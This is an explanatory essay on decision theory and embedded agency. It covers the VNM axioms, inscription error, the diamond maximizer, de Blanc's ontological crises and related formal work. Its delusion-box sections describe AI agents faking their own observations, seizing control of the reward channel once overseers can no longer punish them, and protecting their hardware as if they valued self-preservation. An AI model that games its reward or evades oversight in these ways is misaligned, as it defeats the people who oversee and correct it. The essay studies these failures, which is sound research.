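# Do physical agents have utility functions over physical outcomes?

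## The claim about physical agents and the doubt raised against it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a company, an animal or a robot. A preference is the agent's comparison of two options, and a gamble is an option with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that, of two gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

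A commuter checks the weather forecast before leaving home. She would most like to arrive dry with her hands free, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. This ranking doesn't settle whether she takes the umbrella, because leaving it at home is a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, and she is indifferent at a 20% chance of rain, then carrying the umbrella must be worth 8, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. It follows that she takes the umbrella at a 30% chance of rain, when leaving it is worth 7, and leaves it at 10%, when leaving it is worth 9. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, and the content of the numbers is what they predict about her choices between gambles.

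The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, or VNM theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, gives conditions under which such numbers exist. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, A ~ B when it likes them equally, and pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. There are four axioms:

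- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: no gamble is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it. If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. (The commuter's 20% chance of rain is a case of this.)
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both sides leaves their order alone. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

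If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least as high as under B. Any other function with this property differs from u only in its zero point and unit. The proof constructs these numbers from the preferences, so an agent that obeys the axioms need not contain the numbers, compute them or know about them.

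A Dutch book argument is meant to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise there is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who is 60% sure of rain and also 60% sure of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

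The VNM theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. An outcome is whatever the utility function takes as input, and for the commuter it was a rough description of her arrival at work. When the agent is a physical thing, outcomes are commonly defined in terms of physics. The reasoning is that a person or a computer is part of the world and its choices affect how the world goes, so it has a utility for each way the world could go. This is the physical-outcome model, in which an agent embedded in the physical world has a utility function over the outcomes of the physics it is part of.

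The model comes in different versions because "a way the world could go" may mean a state, the arrangement of things at one moment, or a history, the whole course of events. Imagine a diner who eats an excellent meal and then gladly pays to be hungry again so that he can enjoy another. If outcomes are states, he has paid to go in a circle, from hungry to full and back to hungry. His choices aren't circular if outcomes are histories, because he has paid for a course of events with two good meals in it.

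### Outside the world and inside it

The physical-outcome model takes a theory that suits an agent outside its world and applies it to one that is part of its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, work out what any sequence of presses would do in each, and choose the best sequence. His brain is not in the game, and he never has to think about it.

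AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is an exact mathematical counterpart to Alexei. It considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program in bits, rules out those that conflict with what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so no computer inside one of those environments could run it. Its rewards also arrive through an input channel, so even this model agent has a utility function over what it receives, not over the state of the world beyond the channel.

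The other character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so other parts of the world can change her, and she can change herself. Her action is itself a fact about the world, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose a better action than the rest. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she acts on and reasons about, with no guarantee of a fixed boundary and no computing power from outside that world.

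The five-and-ten problem is a good reason to think that Emmy differs from Alexei in more than having a worse memory. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The probability of its taking the five is then zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the five requires dividing by zero.

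Demski and Garrabrant also describe a version in which the agent takes the wrong bill. The agent is a program with access to its own source code. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The agent would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, because the first half is correct and the second half, a conditional whose condition is false, counts as true in logic. The agent's own logic can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that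 searches long enough finds it and takes the five dollars.

This agent's utility function is just the number of dollars, and nothing is wrong with it. The problem is how the agent uses that function to choose an action, and the VNM theorem has no bearing on that.

### The exchange about foundations

The doubt about the physical-outcome model comes from a discussion of an earlier post by Abram Demski, "Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory". Demski had reviewed the standard defences of expected utility and found that the two best known are circular when combined. The VNM theorem assumes the probabilities in a gamble and derives utility, while the Dutch book argument assumes choice by expected utility and derives probability. He wanted to justify both together, using only arguments in which a violator suffers some actual harm, and thought this might lead to a more general decision theory.

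Scott Garrabrant replied that decision theory has two parts. The first, expected utility theory, is about preferences over various worlds, and he considered it well understood. The second, naturalized decision theory, is about how an agent that is itself part of nature should choose. He considered this part much harder and not well understood at all, and he did not expect work on expected utility theory to lead to progress on it.

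The disagreement drew on the recent success of logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues had developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to prove or refute them. The method is judged by a weakened Dutch book condition, which requires that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits against it at limited risk. Its success suggested that weakening the VNM argument might work similarly for choice. Garrabrant thought the analogy failed. He accepted that reasoning about unproved mathematics is probability theory for a reasoner with limited resources, but denied that naturalized decision theory is expected utility theory for a chooser with limited resources. Even if Demski's approach succeeded completely, it would yield preferences over worlds that contain the agent, which Garrabrant thought was still very far from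 an account of how an agent inside such a world decides. The five-and-ten agent supports his view, since it has such a preference and still loses five dollars.

Demski answered that he, at least, did not understand expected utility well enough, and that the foundations meant to settle the case for it were less solid than he would like. He expected only a theory that handled logical uncertainty and stayed consistent over time, not a full naturalized one.

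Another commenter partly agreed with Garrabrant and went further. The commenter suspected that agents with utility functions over the outcome of the physics they are embedded in are the wrong concept for naturalized agency, particularly for the "motive forces" of things that emerge from the origin of life, evolution, culture and AI research. People often argue for the concept with Dutch books and the VNM theorem, but the commenter thought these arguments were probably invalid for naturalized agents because, taken literally, they assume something like a "view from nowhere" and unbounded computation.

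The comment is only a few sentences long and leaves these assumptions unstated, but they are easy to infer. The philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase "the view from nowhere" for a standpoint that belongs to no one in particular. To apply the VNM theorem, somebody has to lay out the full set of outcomes, attach probabilities to them and present the agent with every possible pair of gambles. A theorist can do this for Alexei, whose world is a game on a screen, but nobody inside the physical world can do it for the physical world. What is laid out would also have to include the agent's own act of choosing.

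Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if an extremely remote digit of π is a 7. An agent with unlimited computing power can work out the digit, so it values the ticket at exactly a dollar or exactly nothing. An agent with finite computing power may reasonably pay ten cents for the ticket, pricing it as a gamble even though the digit is not a matter of chance.

If the commenter is right, the physical-outcome model needs some other kind of support, though it could still be true. The wording "probably", "suspicion" and "if taken literally" also leaves room for a less literal reading of the same theorems. Money pumps are trading schemes that make agents with inconsistent preferences lose money, and whether they still work against a finite trader has to be checked separately for each axiom.

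Demski later gave up part of his position. In *Complete Class*, a sequel to the post, he concluded that Dutch books and money pumps derive rules for real decisions from hypothetical games about money, which he considered a serious flaw in both. He replaced them with a family of results showing that if no other way of deciding does better in every possible world, then the one in question is optimal for some assignment of probabilities to those worlds. These results don't need an imaginary swindler, but they still assume a list of possible worlds and a function that gives the loss from each action in each world. Alexei has that list and function, but Emmy doesn't.

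### Inscription error

The commenter proposed starting again and asking what one can show about coherent naturalized agents while avoiding what Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, calls inscription errors. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith describes a theorist who projects ontological assumptions onto a computational system, its task, or the relation between the two, and then reads those assumptions back off the system "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". (An ontology is the set of objects and properties someone uses to describe the world.)

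This error is easy to make with a thermostat. An engineer lists the possible room temperatures as the device's outcomes, watches it switch the heating on and off, and reports that it prefers a room at 20 degrees. But it was the engineer who chose to describe the outcomes as room temperatures. The device contains a metal strip that closes the heating circuit when the strip is cool and bends away from the contact when it is warm. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the heating stays off while the room goes cold, as we would expect if the device had a preference about the strip's temperature rather than the room's. Without an intervention like this, the engineer could watch the device on ordinary days indefinitely and keep finding evidence for a preference about the room.

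The physical-outcome model can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. The theorist describes the set of outcomes in physical terms, then applies a theorem to get a utility function over them. The function's inputs are physical because the theorist chose them, not because of a discovery about the agent.

### Every behaviour maximizes something

If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018. Let π be a policy, a rule for what a system does in each circumstance. Let u(h) = 1 if the system follows π throughout history h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. Following π then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. Preferences that track the expected value of u obey all four VNM axioms, because this is true for any utility function. The essay *Consequentialists* applies the construction to a rock, which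 then counts as a perfect optimizer for doing exactly what it did.

Saying only that a system has a utility function over histories does not rule out any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. It is compatible even with the behaviour used as an example of foolishness in consistency arguments. If someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps an orange for an apple, some utility function still assigns that history the highest value. The trades are a loss only if we assume that this person cares about the fruit and not about the sequence of trades.

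The claim becomes substantive once we limit what the utility function can take as input. The discussion of *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* includes an argument that some restricted kinds of utility function do not fit an agent that cycles through the same internal states when it could have left itself unchanged.

Defenders of the VNM theorem usually propose a different limit, simplicity. *Consequentialists* sets out this reply at length. It weights utility functions by how simple they are, and counts something as an agent to the extent that a simple one predicts its behaviour. The rock's function only records what the rock has done, so it doesn't help predict what the rock will do next. If someone puts a hundred-dollar bill on top of the rock, nothing happens, although almost any agent could use a hundred dollars. But an observer who considers what a dog wants will foresee that it barks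 at the mailman, while one who treats it as a limp object will not. A being with unlimited computing power could predict the dog from its atoms, so agency on this account is relative to the predictor's resources.

An obvious worry is that what counts as "simple" depends on the language of description. The essay concedes this and compares choosing a language to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where perverse choices are possible but people avoid them well enough in practice. The comparison seems fair for rocks and dogs, but it is less reassuring for intermediate cases such as a bacterium or a committee, where switching between two reasonable languages might change which description is shorter.

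*Consequentialists* also includes a reply to the complaint about unbounded computation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose views the essay sets out to explain. A person who does arithmetic correctly cannot check each statement against every number, but the statements are still true of all numbers because each step follows local rules. In the same way, Yudkowsky holds, a finite creature that has stopped making wasteful trades is an imperfect shadow of a utility maximizer, without needing to compute the whole utility function.

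The essay adds a reason to expect nature to produce such creatures that doesn't depend on swindlers. An animal will starve if some of its reflexes put food into its mouth and others spit it out. An animal whose reflexes all value calories at the same rate wastes less and hunts better in ordinary conditions, so selection favours it.

This claim is different from the one about histories, and much better. It is that the systems selection and training produce tend to behave as some simple utility function would predict, though no theorem establishes this. The argument from selection does support coherence in how these systems handle resources, but that coherence could concern either calories in the world or sweetness on the tongue. A simple policy may also describe a system better than a utility function does. For example, the rulebook is an easy way to describe a clerk who always follows it,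 and a utility function that reproduced his conduct would have to contain the rulebook. But people with time to think in an unfamiliar situation are often easier to predict from their goals than from their habits, so we have to examine the system to find out which description is better.

### Four questions for any physical system

Four questions follow from all this, and the thermostat will do to show how they come apart.

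The question of *object* is whether the behaviour is directed at physical outcomes or at something nearer to the system, such as a sensation, an input signal or its own next action. To avoid inscription error, the candidates have to be separated by intervention, as the candle separates the strip from the room. By that test, the object of the thermostat's behaviour is the strip, which is physical but far from the outcome the engineer had in mind.

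An agent's choices are *consistent* if a single ranking of outcomes fits them all. This can be judged only once the outcomes are specified, because any choices would count as consistent if outcomes were whole histories, and the happy diner would count as inconsistent if they were momentary states. If the outcome is the temperature of the strip, the thermostat's choices are consistent.

The *economy* criterion requires a utility function to predict new behaviour more simply than a description of the mechanism does. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does fails this test, because writing it down requires writing down the system's policy first. A utility function for the thermostat also fails, because "closes the circuit below 20 degrees" is already as short as any statement of its goal.

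The question of *mechanism* is whether anything inside the system represents outcomes and compares them. Yudkowsky's arithmetic example suggests that a system might behave like a maximizer without such a mechanism, so a negative answer does not settle the other three questions. A positive answer would still be strong evidence. One contributor to the discussion of *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* pointed out that if we can look inside the system, we can test the hypothesis that "the agent prefers to travel in circles" by checking what the agent computes with its internal notion of travelling in circles. A thermostat contains a strip, a contact and a screw that sets the gap between them. Nothing in it represents a warmer or colder room that it might bring about instead.

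## A machine designed to value something in the physical world

The engineer who watched the thermostat had to guess at its goal, but the designers of a new machine can write down its goal themselves, in physical terms. If the physical-outcome model fits anything, it should fit a machine like this.

The usual example is the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical program that would turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The article *diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms, where any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. Outcomes are whole histories of the universe, and the utility of a history is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path through space-time. One atom that stays bonded for ten years is worth as much as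 ten atoms that stay bonded for one year.

Theorists chose diamond because it is simple. Human values are complicated, so if nobody could build a machine to serve them, their complexity alone might be the reason. The theorists also assumed the machine had an impossibly large (though finite) computer, so that a lack of computing power couldn't explain a failure either. According to the article, nobody knows how to write the program even with such a simple goal and that much computing power.

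### The delusion box

Rewarding a powerful learner such as AIXI whenever its camera shows diamonds would not make it value diamonds, because it could earn the reward by faking the image. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a machine that is rewarded when smiling human faces appear on its video input. A sufficiently capable machine would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. Overseers could punish such tricks, but the machine would then have reason to behave well only until it could take control of the reward channel.

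Ring and Orseau made this problem precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In their setting, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary act in the world and a program d for the box. When the world produces an observation x, the agent receives d(x). At the start, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any program. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents, all based on AIXI, would use the box to deceive themselves.

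The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it would expect in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least p, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become that sure the box exists.

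The goal-seeking agent needs to reach its goal only once, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. Whether it has reached the goal depends only on its observations. Suppose three fake observations in a row would satisfy the goal, while reaching it without the box would take ten actions. The box is then worth using if its chance of success is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict and permanently stops observing the more complicated world.

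The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of its history h of actions and observations, so it seeks the histories it would have thought least likely. These are the histories that rule out the most hypotheses about the world. The output of a program that the agent wrote itself can't rule out much, and so Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal agent of this type would not consistently use the box. (They call their results "arguments" because not all of them are full proofs.)

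The knowledge-seeking agent still doesn't have a utility function over physical outcomes, because its utility depends only on its history of actions and observations. It keeps observing the world because that is where it finds surprises, and it doesn't otherwise care what the world is like.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose program the environment can overwrite. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box report a reward of zero. A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box then gets full reward at exactly the steps when its original program is intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. An observer who saw it protecting its hardware might conclude that it has a utility function over a physical outcome, its own survival, although its designers gave it only a reward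 signal.

### Computing utility from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard observed that people usually avoid this trap. While writing, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, not about the sight of them. He proposed building agents that work the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the environment in that model.

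In one of his examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false, like a lamp that is on or off. The lamp takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it until the next change. At each step the agent predicts the lamp's state at the next step, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It observes the lamp through a sensor, but it can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it set the sensor's reading to any value.

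The agent first experiments during a training period. It switches the box on for a step or two and forces the reading to change. When it switches the box off, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to contain a separate variable for the lamp.

The designers wrote the utility function before the model existed, so they could not refer to this variable directly and used the description "the environment variable that is observed" instead. Once the model is finished, this description matches the lamp, and the agent scores its guesses against the lamp in its model.

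With the box off, the agent can predict the lamp perfectly on three steps out of four, and on the fourth it has to guess. Its average score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the lamp and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the score compared the guess with the sensor reading instead of the lamp, the agent could switch the box on, write in its own guess and score 1 every time.

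The agent in this example is directly rewarded for knowing something, which makes observation look more important than it is. A diamond maximizer would need observations only to find carbon and check its work. It would have the same reason to leave the box alone, because a model that includes the box will predict that faking a picture of diamonds adds no diamonds. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully deterministic environment has no further need to observe it.

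Hibbard gives two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents. He does prove that an agent of this general type would not rewrite its own utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. That assumption fits Alexei better than Emmy. The approach also depends on the agent's model being correct. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short later defence, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

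### When the model changes

The other drawback is that the designers' description has to match something in a model they have never seen. This is easy for a lamp but much harder for diamonds, because the most accurate model of the universe might not contain anything labelled "carbon".

*A Utility-Maximizing Variant of AIXI* proposes a utility function that takes the world's program and the agent's actions as input, since together these determine everything that happens. A designer who wants the agent to value diamonds must still specify how to find them in the program. AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs that predict its observations, and the article *Ontology Identification* points out that there is no general rule for reading the number of carbon atoms off such a program. A program might predict the camera's output very well while representing the world in a form that no designer anticipated.

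The article then considers restricting the machine's hypotheses. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and let the machine consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. They can then write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Later the machine sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest hypothesis still available to it is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. The machine will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

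Common sense suggests that the machine should instead redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and carry on. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this need to translate a goal into a new ontology an ontological crisis, and proposed a procedure for doing the translation in a simple class of models.

A finite-state model has a fixed number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's matrices are T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same actions and sensor readings.

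De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. He also looks for a map ψ in the opposite direction. (He writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) If the maps are good, an agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model with φ, applying the action there and translating the result back with ψ. Prediction should work in the other direction too, and the translated states should produce the right sensor readings. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimize the total error:

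Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution. D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the columns of P and the corresponding columns of Q. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this divergence is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under p.

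Once the procedure has found φ, it carries the utility function over by giving each new state the average utility of the old states that φ maps it to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and repeatedly made small improvements. It sometimes got stuck in inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs mapped the five cells as follows:

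| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal had been old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as intended. The result is worse in the last column, which applies the same map to the goal of being one step from the right end. An agent with that goal would now consider the middle cell about half as good as its goal. Nothing in its original goal implies this value, which comes from the procedure's uncertainty about how to match the cells.

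Sometimes several maps do equally well. For example, suppose a coin lies under a cup. The agent can leave the coin alone or turn it over, but its sensor detects only the cup. The agent's old model has two states, heads with utility 1 and tails with utility 0. Its new physics also describes the coin with two states, X and Y. In both models, leaving the coin alone preserves the state and turning it over switches to the other state, so the matrices are the same.

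Matching X with heads and Y with tails gives zero error, and so does matching X with tails and Y with heads. The first match makes the agent want X, and the second makes it want Y. A compromise that maps each new state to heads or tails with equal probability has an error of 8 bits (one bit for each of two columns, for two actions, in two directions) and would leave the agent indifferent about the coin. The procedure has no basis for choosing between the two perfect maps because de Blanc deliberately made it ignore the names of states, and only the name "heads" recorded which state the designers meant. An action that let the agent look under the cup would break the tie, since the two states would then produce different readings.

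Even a unique best map may settle questions the designers never considered. *Ontology identification* asks whether a diamond maximizer that has discovered neutrons should count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. It compares this to people deciding how far their concern for persons extends to chimpanzees. De Blanc's procedure would decide by structural similarity, which may have little to do with why people wanted diamonds.

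The article's suggestions include limiting the machine to models written in a language of causes and categories, so that it could look for whatever causes its pictures of diamonds. The machine could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases, though it would then need to find "programmers" in the new ontology. A realistic machine would probably face the problem well before it discovered new physics. It would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and even adopting a more efficient way to represent diamonds would require it to translate its goal.

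Before the machine discovered nuclei, its utility function was defined over universes of indivisible atoms, which don't include ours. Afterwards, its utilities for our universe depended on how its original goal was translated into the new theory, and the goal did not determine that translation. The designers gave the machine a utility function over the states of a physical theory, which is weaker than giving it one over the outcomes of the physics it is part of. Preferences over propositions might need less translation, since they don't require a complete list of states.

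### An agent that the universe runs

Hibbard's and de Blanc's agents still do their thinking somewhere outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this separation. Their agent is a string of bits in the environment, and the environment itself carries out the agent's computation, as our universe does for a laptop. The best agent is the initial string π₁, no longer than l bits, that has the highest value V(π₁), where

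V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

and the sum runs over every possible πₜ. Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ gives the probability of that content given everything that came before. The function u assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the sequence so far, and the weights γₜ determine how much each step counts.

The formula has no separate actions or observations, because the environment can read and write the agent's bits directly. It also has no separate limit on thinking time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. It does need the limit l on the length of the initial program, because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. The agent may later grow past this limit.

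Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 once it is gone. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose the formula is used to compare two programs. One stays where it is, and its heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step. The other moves to a shelter. Its heart has an 80% chance of surviving the move, and if it survives, it is safe from then on. If only the first two steps count, with equal weight, staying is worth (0.9 + 0.81)/2 = 0.855 and moving is worth 0.8. If the first ten steps count equally, staying is worth about 0.59 and moving is still worth 0.8.

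After the first step, πₜ need not refer to the agent's original cells. Orseau and Ring allow it to cover the whole environment, so u could, for example, count all the live cells in the grid. Then u is a utility function over physical outcomes in the full sense, and the agent is a physical part of the world where those outcomes happen.

But the utility function isn't part of that world. Orseau and Ring point out that u and the weights γₜ belong to the definition of V and need not be represented in the best program. The probabilities ρ, the limit l and the comparison of all possible programs are also outside the physics. If a passive wall of cells protected the heart better than any clever program of the same length, the wall would be the optimal agent. Orseau and Ring say that whoever selects the initial program, such as its programmers, makes the only genuine choice. They add that the programmers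 are part of the environment, so the universe's initial conditions ultimately produce the agent.

Selecting programs from outside also avoids a difficulty that an agent inside the world might face. To calculate the effects of its actions, an embedded agent has to reason about a world that contains its own calculation. Orseau and Ring don't need to solve this problem, because their formula gives a higher value to programs that handle it well. An agent that has to choose its own successors can't rely on this outside selection. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive version of such an agent can reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

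Embedding an agent in the world also doesn't give it a goal about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied what they call a physicalistic model, in which the environment contains hidden facts about the agent that can influence both its actions and its percepts. The agent's utility is still a function of its percepts, much as in AIXI.

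### What the formal problem leaves out

Soares asks what it would take just to state the problem that a diamond maximizer has to solve. He scores an agent by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time, and then looks for a formal problem in which this score makes sense. The equivalent problem for AIXI is well defined, because Hutter specified the possible environments, their weights and the agent's score.

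None of these choices carries over directly to an agent inside its environment. Most computable environments don't contain the agent, and there is no accepted definition of what it means for an environment to contain a given program. It is also unclear how to weight possible realities by simplicity, or how to score learning when an agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. Soares doesn't think Orseau and Ring's formula helps much here, because its user must supply ρ, which already contains the user's beliefs about the universe.

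Limiting AIXI's computing power doesn't solve the problem either. A version that considers only environments that take at most t steps of computation per turn needs more than t steps per turn to consider them all. Any universe that runs this agent must also take more than t steps per turn, so the agent assigns zero probability to the universe it is in.

Soares also describes a game in which thinking has physical effects. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can easily take one, or it can take all ten by breaking a code, which takes a lot of computation. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. AIXI's framework can't represent this game, because the environment in that framework responds only to the agent's actions, not to the heat from its computation. Scoring an agent in this game requires locating it in the physical world and working out what it could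 have done on its particular hardware. This raises again the five-and-ten agent's difficulty with actions it doesn't take.

Even with all of that, somebody would still have to find the carbon atoms in the description of the environment. Soares considers this problem open and calls de Blanc's work a preliminary examination of it.

### The four questions for a designed machine

Designers can stipulate that the machine's goal is diamond, but they write that goal in the terms of some physical theory. We can test what the goal is about by showing the machine evidence that the theory is wrong, much like holding a candle under the thermostat's strip. The machine that can only model the world as made of indivisible atoms fails this test, because it goes on pursuing diamonds in an imaginary universe. Designers can't stipulate what a trained system pursues, because nobody writes its goal down.

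The machine's choices are consistent as long as its model stays the same, because it always maximizes the expected value of one function. A change of ontology can break this consistency. Before adopting its new physics, the agent with the coin would spend resources to turn it heads up. If it then matched heads in its old model to tails in the new one, it would spend more to turn the coin back, and no single ranking of heads and tails fits both choices.

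A working diamond maximizer would do very well on economy, because someone who knew only its goal could predict that it would collect carbon and build presses. This advantage depends on the machine being competent and sharing our ontology. To predict the machine that believes in a giant atomic computer, we would need to know which hypotheses it can consider, and that is a large part of its mechanism.

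Hibbard's agent clearly has a mechanism for valuing physical outcomes. It contains a model of the world, calculates the utility of the states in that model and compares its actions by the results. Orseau and Ring's agent need not contain such a mechanism. If the best program of the permitted length is a wall, only the calculation that selected it compared outcomes.

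## An agent that lacks a complete description of its universe

A diamond maximizer starts with a physical theory, but most agents don't have one. A carpenter who has never heard of quantum fields can still care about her tables and her friends and make sensible choices about both. She would make the same choices if physicists announced that the fields were made of something else. But if outcomes are complete states or histories of the fields, the physical-outcome model gives her a utility function whose inputs she couldn't describe, let alone compare.

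Abram Demski objected to the model on these grounds in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He called the view he was criticizing "reductive utility" and split it into three claims. The first is that possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which of them is real. The second is that the agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a number. The third is that this function is computable, meaning that a program given the description of a world could calculate its utility to any desired precision. Demski had heard people defend this view in conversation but couldn't recall seeing it in writing.

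On this view, the description of a world mentions only its basic constituents, so the utility function has to derive everything else from them. If the carpenter values beauty, her utility function must include a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The view also leaves her nothing to be unsure about once the physical facts are settled, because whether a table is beautiful would have to follow from those facts.

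A defender could reply that an agent doesn't need to know its own utility function, since the VNM theorem doesn't require the agent to contain the utilities. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) works out this idea in detail. Its worlds are cellular automata, and its utility functions take entire histories of the grid as input. For any pattern of cells, Oesterheld takes the probability that someone who wanted to maximize a given function would have chosen that pattern, and combines it with a prior that favours simple functions. This gives every pattern a probability distribution over utility functions, whether or not the pattern can represent anything. But Oesterheld accepts that in a purely physical world the "true intentions" he is estimating don't really exist, because there is only the pattern. The theorist supplies the histories on which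 the utility functions are defined, which is how an inscription error begins.

### Value without worlds

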